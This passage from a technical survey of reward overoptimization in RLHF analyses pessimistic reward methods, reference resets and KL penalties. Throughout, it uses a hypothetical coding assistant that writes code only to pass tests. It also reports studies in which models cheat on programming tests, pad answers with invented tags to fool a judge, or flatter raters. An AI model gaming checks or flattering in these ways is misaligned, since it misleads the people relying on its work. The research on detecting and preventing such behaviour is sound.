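| Garbled text | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

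The average ranks the garbled text first. The other two rules rank it last, but they rank the test-only code first, which the four models agree on.

Researchers still use these rules. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum of the rewards implied by several DPO policies. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses the disagreement among three small reward models to study what happens when a conservatively trained model continues learning online.

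### One formula for the three rules

For years developers had little principled guidance on which rule to prefer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They replace the single score with a probability distribution p over the possible rewards for each answer. An imaginary adversary may then choose a worse distribution Q, at a cost proportional to its KL divergence from p:

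$$\tilde r = \inf_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The second step uses the same algebra as the derivation of the KL-optimal policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice is found by multiplying p by exp(−r/β) and normalizing the result.

The result approaches the average when β is very large, because the adversary then has little effect, and approaches the minimum as β goes to zero. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

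For the four scores of garbled text, the exact formula and the variance rule agree only when β is large.

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | −9.5 |

At β = 0.2, the variance rule gives −9.5 even though no ensemble member scored the text below 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the shape of a distribution from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent with five members.

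Pessimism requires a separate decision to guard against the worst case, because treating the reward as evidence, as in the Bayesian account of the KL penalty, does not lower uncertain rewards. Averaging the likelihood exp(r/β) over p gives an effective reward of β ln E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the average reward. With β = 1, garbled text would get 4.76 instead of 3.0, because the exponential gives the highest scores the most weight.

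Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, so there is no extra setting to tune. They acknowledge that the two need not be equal, but ran no experiments on whether equal values work well.

### Errors that every member shares

Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members can make the same mistakes. Adding members doesn't solve this. Suppose every member overrates an answer by 3 points, and each also has an individual error with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the minimum of four scores lowers the result by 1.03 on average, and taking the minimum of ten lowers it by 1.54, which still leaves about half of the shared error. The variance among the scores settles near 1 as the ensemble grows, regardless of the size of the shared error.

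In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found shared errors. They trained a language model against ensembles of four reward models, using the minimum in some runs and the variance rule in others, and the language model still overoptimized with both methods. They suggest that several reward models can consistently overrate the same unfamiliar answers, and that such answers become more frequent as training goes on.

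### Caution

Ensembles are also expensive, since good reward models cost about as much to train as the language models they are built on. Yu and colleagues' method needs only one. They call it caution, the reverse of curiosity, which is a technique that rewards exploring agents for reaching situations a network predicts badly. Caution works in five steps:

1. Freeze the reward model and treat the output of its early layers as a description of each answer.
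2. Sample answers from the base policy on a set of prompts. Nobody has to label them.
3. Train a second, usually much simpler, network to reproduce the descriptions of these answers.
4. For each of N new answers, measure the second network's squared error and subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score.
5. Return the answer with the highest result.

The second network was trained only on typical answers, so its error tends to be larger on unusual ones. Lowering the reward for those answers differs from the chi-squared version of best-of-N, which limits how far the whole distribution of answers can move.

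Yu and colleagues trained the second network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then used it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the result at the best N in brackets.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 80.3 (81.3) | 81.1 (82.6) |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5 (11.5) | 11.9 (13.6) | 10.1 (12.3) |
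| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 1.7 (17.3) | 22.1 (22.9) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On GSM8K the combination did best, reducing the fall in accuracy at large N from 7.7 points to 1.5. (Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising throughout, which doesn't quite match the remaining fall.) But the penalty alone came within a point of the combination, so most of the improvement came from preferring typical answers, regardless of how the reward model scored them.

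The reward model did worse on BigBench-Hard. Its accuracy fell from 17.3 percent at the best N to 1.7 percent at N = 512, so the highest scores went almost entirely to wrong answers. Combining the reward with the penalty gave half the accuracy of the penalty alone, so the penalty was useful here as a replacement for the reward rather than a correction to it. Since N = 1 means no selection, the base policy can't have been right much more than 17.3 percent of the time, and choosing its most typical answers improved on that. Yu and colleagues suggest that superficial features dominate the reward model's scores on problems much harder than its training data.

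A developer would need to know which of these situations applies before deciding how much weight to give the reward. On GSM8K, the best weight for the penalty was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and anything from 0.6 up gave similar results. On the two harder sets, using the penalty alone (a weight of 1) worked better than mixing it with the reward. Yu and colleagues could compare the weights this way because they had the correct answers.

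One example suggests that formatting accounts for part of the effect. The prompts asked for the final number on a marked line. Of 1,000 answers to one problem, the one the reward model scored highest was long, mixed up two people's quantities and left out the marked line. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. For another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first.

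At the 0.8 weight, accuracy fell from 81.0 to 74.9 percent when the second network had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features. Larger versions of the second network had about half the error of the simple ones but gave lower accuracy, because they could reproduce unfamiliar answers too.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear model. They assume that the reward model is exactly right along the directions that matter for true quality and wrong only along other, unfamiliar directions. The coding assistant's test-only code would violate this assumption. A training sample of 10,000 base-policy responses would contain about 499 examples of such code, so the second network would learn to reproduce it as well as it reproduces honest fixes.

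### Outliers in a compressed reward model

A detector's success depends on which features it examines, so *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) changes the features. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a small, noisy summary before scoring it, and training penalizes the amount of information the summary carries. The summary should then keep mostly what helps predict human preferences, and fewer irrelevant details that the model might wrongly learn to reward.

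They then compare new answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. If the earlier answers' summaries have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of a new summary s is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several features, a deviation counts for more in directions where the earlier answers varied little. During reinforcement learning, each answer's reward is its score minus γD, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

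Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare the responses. On requests for help, the version based on Llama 2 won 45.5 percent of comparisons and lost 16.7 percent against a model trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. It won 66.3 percent and lost 9.6 percent against a model trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

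The distance penalty mattered most on prompts that test whether a model avoids harm. On those prompts, the Qwen version of InfoRM without the distance penalty won 29.7 percent of comparisons against the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8 percent. With the distance penalty, it won 33.9 percent and lost 27.1 percent.

The same distance can also be used to detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues set a threshold distance from the earlier answers that fewer than 1 percent of answers should exceed by chance, then measure the share that exceed it. This share stayed low early in training and rose sharply as reward hacking set in, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training without measuring the true reward.

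The alarm's reliability depends on which hacks it has to detect. Miao and colleagues checked that hacked answers were outliers by having GPT-4 identify the hacked answers from a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution, straying from the question and repetition. A new kind of exploit, or one that GPT-4 mistook for a good answer, would have counted as normal. They also found that outliers among an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to hacking. Yu and colleagues got useful warnings from such features, but on a different task and with a different measure of unfamiliarity.

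For the coding assistant, the method could in principle catch even the test-only code. Suppose the summary records only which of the four responses an answer is. The squared distance of a response with base probability p is then 1/p − 1. Taking square roots gives distances of 0.65 for the ordinary fix, 1.7 for the careful fix, 4.4 for test-only code and 100 for garbled text. With γ between about 0.08 and 0.18, the careful fix gets the highest penalized reward, because the test-only code is rarer and scores only slightly higher before the penalty.

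However, the compression may remove this protection. If the raters only looked at whether the tests passed, the difference between an honest fix and test-only code would not help predict their choices. A summary trained to discard everything irrelevant to those choices would tend to lose that difference, so the two would have similar summaries.

### Blocking unsupported tokens

Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), looks for unfamiliarity one token at a time. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. BSPO keeps both parts and trains the prediction part on the answers in the preference data, so the reward model can also estimate how likely each token would be in that data. This estimate is a more direct measure of what the reward model was trained on than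 distance from the base policy.

During reinforcement learning, BSPO treats a token as unsupported if this estimated probability is too low. Writing μ(a|s) for the probability, the value of adding token a to the text s is

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \mu(a|s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where s′ is the text with the token added, γ is the discount factor and Q_min is the lowest possible value. As in offline reinforcement learning, the low value also spreads back to earlier tokens that tend to lead to unsupported ones. Once the policy avoids unsupported tokens, the values of all the others are the same as without the method. Dai and colleagues prove that in this idealized form the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

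In practice, the cutoff is a probability of one in 10,000 instead of zero, because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability. The method therefore catches single unlikely tokens but not unlikely combinations of tokens. A 200-token answer would pass if each token had a probability of one in a thousand, although the whole answer would have a probability of 10^−600.

Dai and colleagues first checked that unsupported tokens were a sign of unreliable scores. They paired answers produced during training with answers from the starting model and used a larger gold model to label the better answer in each pair. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model 75.9 percent of the time when the answers contained only supported tokens and 58.1 percent of the time when they contained unsupported ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method therefore steers the policy away from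 scores that are only slightly better than chance, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors on supported answers, where it is wrong in about a quarter of comparisons.

Dai and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model against proxy reward models of three sizes. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising, even at KL divergences where it had begun to fall in the runs with only a KL penalty. It also ended higher than with a KL penalty, an ensemble or a cap on the proxy reward. Like Gao and colleagues' experiments, this one leaves out mistakes by the raters. They add that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answer.

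### Training the reward model against an adversary

A reward model can also become pessimistic without any measure of unfamiliarity. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for the lowest reward that still explains the human comparisons. Their method, PET (for pessimistic reward fine-tuning), begins with an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

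1. Draw 64 answers to each prompt from the base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Measure how far its score exceeds that of an answer from a fixed reference policy.
3. Adjust the reward model to shrink this lead while still predicting the human choices well.

In symbols, PET minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{best-of-}N\text{ answer}) - r(\text{reference answer})\big] + w\,L(r),$$

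where L(r) measures how badly r predicts the human comparisons and w is the weight on that. This began as a contest in which a policy tries to score highly and the reward model tries to hold it down. Best-of-N turns it into a simpler problem, because selecting by the current reward is already the best the policy can do within this class of strategies.

If the coding assistant's raters never compared garbled text with anything, lowering the text's score doesn't make any prediction worse. The score of test-only code is harder to lower. A score of 1.0 implies that people prefer the code to an ordinary fix 60 percent of the time, and if they do, a lower score would fit the data less well.

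Xu and colleagues then trained the policy on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. They tested this on summarizing online posts with 1-billion-parameter models. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
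| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward led to severe overoptimization, but the PET reward did not. A policy can evidently move more than 100 nats from its starting point and still write decent summaries, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. However, PET improved summaries by only 0.6 points over the usual method. Its advantage was larger in continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 compared with 95.0 for the best alternative, DPO.

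Under best-of-N selection, PET raised the win rate from 28.4 to 38.2 percent when the system drew 16 answers, but only from 34.2 to 36.8 percent when it drew 128.

A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that PET also removed most of the reward model's bias toward long answers. This is encouraging because all the members of an ensemble tend to share this bias. PET can probably remove such a bias only to the extent that a reward model can fit the human comparisons without it.

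### Pessimism about preferences

Some developers train a model that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one. This can capture circular preferences, where people favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Developers then train the policy to produce answers that beat an opponent's. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows that the obvious way to add pessimism to this training can push a policy toward unfamiliar answers.

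In one example, people always prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and nobody has ever compared either with answer 3. The policy prepares for the worst opponent and the worst preferences that fit the data. If it always gives answer 1, it could lose every comparison to an opponent that gives answer 3, because people might always prefer answer 3. Always giving answer 3 carries the same risk against an opponent that gives answer 1. The most cautious policy therefore gives answer 1 half the time and the untested answer 3 the other half, which guarantees that it wins a quarter of the comparisons.

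Gupta and colleagues solve this by limiting the opponent to answers that the data cover well. Always giving answer 1 then wins at least half the comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. They prove that a policy trained this way does at least as well as any well-covered policy in a direct comparison, apart from an error that depends on how precisely the data determine the preferences.

The practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy against an average of its own past versions while adjusting the preference model to make the policy lose. It penalizes changes to the preference model's predictions on familiar answers. PRPO does the same with a reward model in place of the preference model.

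On the summarization task, a Gemini model preferred P3O's summaries to those of three methods without pessimism in 63 to 66 percent of comparisons, and PRPO's in 58 to 60 percent. The other methods' summaries kept getting longer, while those of P3O and PRPO settled at about the length of the summaries people had preferred. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm and one of the three methods without pessimism, stayed closer to its starting point in KL divergence than P3O or PRPO did, so a KL penalty would have penalized it less despite its padded summaries.

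On the helpful-assistant task, P3O won only 33 percent of its comparisons with Nash-EMA, a similar method without pessimism. Nash-EMA's answers were 40 to 50 percent longer than P3O's, and more than half of them were lists. When Gupta and colleagues instructed the judge to consider brevity as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO came out ahead. They note that the judge had originally favoured long answers, as did the preference model used in training. If an evaluator shares the reward model's bias, it will score a successful exploit as an improvement.

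### Confident errors

All these methods need some sign that a score might be wrong, but a reward model can be wrong without any such sign. Hahami and colleagues require calibration, meaning that the spread of possible rewards has to match the actual uncertainty about the reward. The usual training makes this harder because it gives a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference the same label. They recommend recording how confident annotators are and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

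This improves the reward model's estimate of what people will choose. If 60 percent of raters prefer code written only to pass the tests over an ordinary fix, a model that predicts 60 percent is calibrated, even if those raters are wrong about the code.

With β = 0.2, the variance rule subtracts 2.5σ² from the average score. It would lower test-only code from 1.0 to the careful fix's 0.8 only if the reward model's standard deviation were at least 0.28 for the code and almost zero for the fix. More ratings of the same kind would reduce the standard deviation for the code, and so shrink the penalty.

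*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* lowers a reward where three simulated annotators disagree, as well as where the models do. This could catch an exploit that some annotators recognise, but not a mistake that all of them make.

The proofs for PET and P3O both assume that the true reward, or the true preference, is among the candidates that fit the human comparisons, so that the worst case over those candidates accounts for the true one. If the raters consistently approve of test-only code, the true reward fits their choices badly and the search excludes it. Even the most pessimistic of the remaining candidates may then rank the exploit first.

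## What continued online training does to the constraint

A penalty on unfamiliar actions needs a record of what is familiar. In offline learning, that record is the log, which never changes. In online reinforcement learning, a language model writes new answers, receives rewards for them and trains on the results, often for many rounds. If developers update the reference policy or a detector of unusual answers during training, behaviour that was rare at the start can later count as familiar.

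### How small steps add up

Suppose an exploit makes up 0.01 percent of the base policy's answers, and a constraint lets any answer become at most ten times as common as it is under the reference policy. With the base policy as a fixed reference, the exploit can never exceed 0.1 percent of answers. If developers replace the reference with the latest policy after each round, the limit rises tenfold each time, from 0.1 percent after the first round to 100 percent after the fourth.

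A KL penalty accumulates in the same way. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), apart from rescaling, so after t rounds with a reset between them the best policy is

$$\pi_t(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,e^{t\,r(a)/\beta}.$$

Ackermann and colleagues note that a single run with the weaker penalty β/t has the same solution. For the coding assistant, repeated rounds with β = 1 give these results.

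| Rounds | Test-only code | Garbled text | True reward | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from base policy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 0.1% | 0.643 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 0.632 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 11% | 9% | 0.570 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 8% | 50% | 0.309 | 0.54 | 3.95 |
| 5 | 2% | 90% | 0.057 | 0.38 | 8.02 |

Each of the five rounds moves the policy at most 0.54 nats from its current reference, and the five divergences add up to about 1.1 nats. The policy still ends 8 nats from where it began, because the KL divergences between successive policies can add up to much less than the divergence between the first and the last. A developer who monitored only the distance from the latest reference would see little reason to worry.

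Making the exploit rarer in the base policy delays it only briefly. Garbled text overtakes the careful fix in the fourth round. If garbled text were a thousand times rarer in the base policy, it would overtake the fix in the seventh.

Detectors of unusual answers can drift too. If developers retrained Yu and colleagues' second network on 10,000 answers from the third round, about 920 would be garbled text, which the network would learn to reproduce.

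Fresh outputs also give people a chance to catch the exploit. A sample of 500 answers from the base policy would probably contain no garbled text, but one from the second round would contain about five examples to label. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this cycle of retraining the reward model, with a gold model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank with each round, although the gains began to level off after three. Restarting the policy from the base model each time was the most robust choice, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Fresh outputs would not help with the test-only code, because the same raters would still approve it.

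### Why developers reset the reference

The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that in long runs, as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the KL term comes to dominate the training objective and the updates shrink. The paper's remedy is to copy a recent version of the policy into the reference from time to time and restart the optimizer.

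*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed reference can stall learning even when the base policy is good. In the paper's example, the base policy gives the best answer at least one time in six. REINFORCE then makes that answer exponentially rarer while the average reward rises. Once the best answer has almost disappeared, the signal that would bring it back is almost gone too, and the reward stays flat for a very long time. A KL penalty to the base policy doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to stop the collapse.

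With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and take a small, reliable step. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the shortfall in average reward after t rounds is at most

$$\frac{\beta \ln C}{t},$$

where C is the average number of draws the base policy needs to produce a best answer. Huang and colleagues prove similar guarantees for simplified versions of several widely used algorithms.

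"Best" here means best according to the reward used in training. For the coding assistant, that is the garbled text, with C = 10,000, so the theorem guarantees that resets will lead to the exploit efficiently.

Real training doesn't always match the formula. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize online posts and judged them with a gold reward model. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 78.1 percent of comparisons against reference summaries with resets and 62.2 percent with a fixed reference model, and no fixed β that they tried matched the resets. Resets didn't help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which won 82.0 percent with them and 82.5 percent without. On a general instruction-following task, resets helped the smallest of three models slightly and did worse than the fixed penalty on the other two.

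Their explanation is that late in each round, after the reward has levelled off, the policy settles into a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate, and the next round starts from there. A run may also end before a rare exploit appears. *DAPO*, for instance, samples 8,192 answers per batch, so an exploit with a probability of 0.01 percent appears less than once per batch on average. Once it appears and earns a high reward, later batches will contain more of it.

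### Checked rewards and the disappearing KL term

Many reasoning models now train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a final number matches the known answer. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but developers now disagree about whether to keep it.

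*DAPO* dropped the KL penalty because training for long reasoning moves a model far from its starting point anyway. It also replaced the reward model with a check of the final answer to avoid reward hacking. The paper reports how much each of its main changes added to a competition mathematics score, which rose from 30 to 50 percent, but gives no figure for removing the KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, while those of Kimi kept it for stability.

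Some reasons for weakening or omitting the penalty are more practical. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the reference model would not fit in the memory of its two GPUs alongside the policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) tunes the penalty's strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) probably continued this practice, since it describes training specialist models with settings close to its predecessor's.

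Other developers found that training broke down without the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing it easily led to collapse, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty got steadily worse on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The penalty in that paper measured distance from the policy that had generated the current batch, which amounted to resetting the reference at every batch. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that the case for removal applies mostly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. It credits the penalty with keeping answers varied and limiting overfitting to spurious rewards. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, keeps the penalty partly to prevent "exploitative outputs".

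A KL term does not necessarily restrain the policy much. *Euston* (2026) used a KL coefficient of 0.001 to train a model to give true-or-false answers to mathematical questions, and acknowledges that this leaves the policy substantial freedom. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the KL-optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and more than 10^400 at β = 0.001. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figures, but a coefficient this small can hardly suppress a rare answer that passes the check. It probably mainly stabilises training.

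Even a tiny KL penalty can matter when several answers tie for the highest reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many policies maximize a pass-or-fail reward, and the KL term favours the one that keeps passing answers in the same proportions as the base policy. Suppose a checker passes only the coding assistant's careful fixes and test-only code. With a very small β, the best policy writes careful fixes 83 percent of the time and test-only code 17 percent, for a true reward of 0.75. Without the penalty, a policy that writes nothing but test-only code does equally well on the training objective.

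### Does the penalty prevent hacking here?

The argument that checked rewards need no constraint depends on the check being hard to fool. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, warns that environments where an agent can run code are vulnerable to leaked solutions and test tampering. The model's developers therefore removed task identifiers that pointed to the original problem where necessary. In the visual-spatial study, some answers contained an empty reasoning section in the correct format. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded some answers with extra formatting tags.

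Ackermann and colleagues compared an exact check with a language model judge on school mathematics. Both versions included a reward for correct formatting. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after training.

| Reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact check, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Exact check, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
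| Judge, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the exact check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by almost eight points and made little difference to the larger one. The larger model's accuracy collapsed when it was trained with the judge and no penalty, because unpenalized models learned to add surplus brackets and invented tags that made the judge accept wrong answers, even though it was given the correct ones.

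A KL penalty does not always prevent reward hacking when the judge is weak. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 on tasks without a checkable answer, and every policy showed similar reward hacking when a stronger judge evaluated it. The penalty's effectiveness may depend on how unusual the exploit is. Invented tags are rare in the base policy's output, so the penalty strongly discourages them, whereas persuasive but poor writing may be much closer to what the model already produces.

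### What conservatism costs in exploration

A reference policy can discourage exploration in the situations where it is least reliable. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated robots that learn online with a KL penalty for departing from an imitation of an expert. The imitation is a neural network that predicts an average action and a variance around it. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the variance collapsed toward zero, even though the network should be unsure there.

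For two normal distributions, the KL divergence contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where μ and μ₀ are the average actions of the agent and the imitation, and σ₀ is the imitation's standard deviation. If the averages differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.5 and 50 nats when σ₀ is 0.05. The penalty therefore pulls the agent hardest toward the imitation's guesses in places where the imitation has no data. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, fixed the problem and outperformed the leading alternatives on several robot tasks.

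Clipping creates a similar trade-off in language model training, because it discourages large changes from the policy that generated the current batch. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* attributes a rapid loss of variety in the model's answers to this difference. Raising the upper limit to 28 percent kept the answers more varied and added two points to the mathematics score.

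Exploits get the same extra room. A token whose probability rises by the full 20 percent in every batch goes from 0.01 percent to 10 percent in 38 batches. With a 28 percent rise, it takes only 28 batches. Because each batch starts from the latest policy, clipping limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far it can eventually go.

### A claim that conservatism increases hacking

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that conservative offline training makes reward hacking worse once online training begins. The experiment used three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each trained with DPO on general preference data at a different penalty strength β (0.31, 1.00 or 2.38). Each copy then trained online on school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

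To measure damage, the study divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for the three values of β. The proposed explanation is that conservative training narrows the range of a model's answers, which leaves online training fewer ways to improve and steers it toward the reward models' errors.

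Three results in increasing order are weak evidence of a trend. Three numbers can fall in six orders, so chance would produce this one with probability 1/6, or 1/3 for a test that also counts the reverse order. The paper nevertheless claims significance at p < 0.05. It reports no repeated runs, although its suggested protocol calls for at least three. Its recommended β of about 1.08 comes from a curve with three adjustable parameters, which, as the paper acknowledges, fits three points exactly.

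The damage measure has a more serious problem. The difference between the two rescaled rewards was negative for most of the run, which by the paper's definition is the opposite of hacking. For the lowest β, it reached about −3 million. The most likely cause is division by a number close to zero. If the model got no answers right in the first measurement, the formula would divide every later accuracy by about 0.00000012, and an accuracy of 36 percent would produce a difference of −3 million. Because the total counts only positive differences, it would then ignore every measurement in which the model got anything right, making the least conservative copy look safer than it was.

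The explanation also fits the data poorly. Entropy, which measures how varied the answers are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three copies before online training, and it rose slightly for the most conservative copy during training. The paper states a proposition that a higher β cannot increase entropy, but its proof concludes that a higher β cannot reduce it. Neither claim holds in general, because the proof omits a term that depends on the base policy. For the coding assistant, the entropy of the KL-optimal policy rises from 0.42 nats at β = 0.2 to 0.94 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0.83 at β = 1.

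The study also did not isolate the effect of offline conservatism. The penalty during online training also depended on β, so the copies differed in both stages. An effect of the online penalty could therefore look like an effect of the earlier training.

The more conservative copies wrote answers that were closer, on average, to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed about them more, with average disagreements of 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09. If that holds up, similarity to the training data does not reliably show which scores can be trusted. The online penalty measured each copy's distance from its own DPO checkpoint, so the first stage's conservatism did not limit how far the second stage could move the copy from the original model. A clearer test would use the same online penalty for every copy, repeat each run several times and report accuracy without rescaling it.

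## Exploits the base distribution already contains

Resetting the reference policy can make a rare exploit familiar, but some exploits look familiar from the start. The base policy may already use them, or raters may reward them. An exploit can also consist of steps that are each ordinary, or occur in a context where the base policy would also cheat. In these cases, a penalty on unfamiliar actions can work as designed and still fail to prevent the exploit.

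### Shortcuts the base policy already takes

If a base policy cheats with probability p, a policy that always cheats, using the same mix of cheats, has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from it. For the coding assistant, this is 3.0 nats for test-only code and 9.2 nats for garbled text. A limit below 3 nats would also block improvements. If an excellent kind of fix appeared in one response in a hundred, always writing it would require a divergence of 4.6 nats, so any limit that allowed this improvement would also let the assistant write nothing but test-only code.

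*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often language models take such shortcuts. The researchers altered the tests in two sets of programming problems so that the tests contradicted the written task, and told the models to put the task first. A model could pass only by violating the task, so its pass rate was its cheating rate. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76 percent of repairs to large software projects when one test was wrong, and on 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong test, it cheated 2.9 percent of the time.

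If developers used GPT-5 as the base policy for more training on such repairs, a policy that always cheats would need to diverge from it by only 0.3 to 0.6 nats. But these tasks have no honest way to pass, so the cheating rates probably overstate how often the model cheats on solvable tasks. The rates also come from a finished model, so they can't show whether it learned to cheat from its original training text or from reinforcement learning.

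### Flaws that raters reward

Raters can prefer an answer for bad reasons, such as flattery or length. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives sycophancy, telling users what they probably want to hear, as a case where human ratings are the wrong reward.

Suppose raters choose between two equally good answers, one flattering and one plain, and pick the flattering one 60 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then values flattery at ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points of reward. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.20, so a pessimistic reward model that subtracts two standard errors gives flattery no credit. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02 and flattery gets 0.36 points, because the raters really do prefer it.

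A small bias in the reward can change behaviour a lot. If the base policy flatters in 10 percent of its answers, and flattery earns an extra reward of 0.41, the KL-optimal policy with β = 0.1 flatters in 86 percent, at a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats from the base policy. An ensemble of reward models won't help if all its members were trained on ratings from the same people, and a detector of unusual answers is unlikely to flag flattery, because the base policy already produces it often.

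The comparisons can't show whether a preference is a flaw. People might prefer long answers because the extra detail is useful or because length looks like effort, and the same votes fit both explanations. Designers need other evidence, such as whether users who got the longer answers solved their problems more often.

### Ordinary steps toward an unusual outcome

A long series of familiar actions can lead somewhere the base policy almost never goes. For example, a simplified insulin pump might give either a slightly small or a slightly large dose at each step. The base policy chooses each half the time, while a new policy gives the small dose 60 percent of the time. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats per step. After 400 steps, the new policy has given an average of 80 more small doses than large ones. This difference averages zero under the base policy, with a standard deviation of 20, so the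 new policy typically leaves the patient four standard deviations from the base policy's average. The chi-squared divergence is 0.04 for a single step and about 6.5 million for the total dose after 400 steps.

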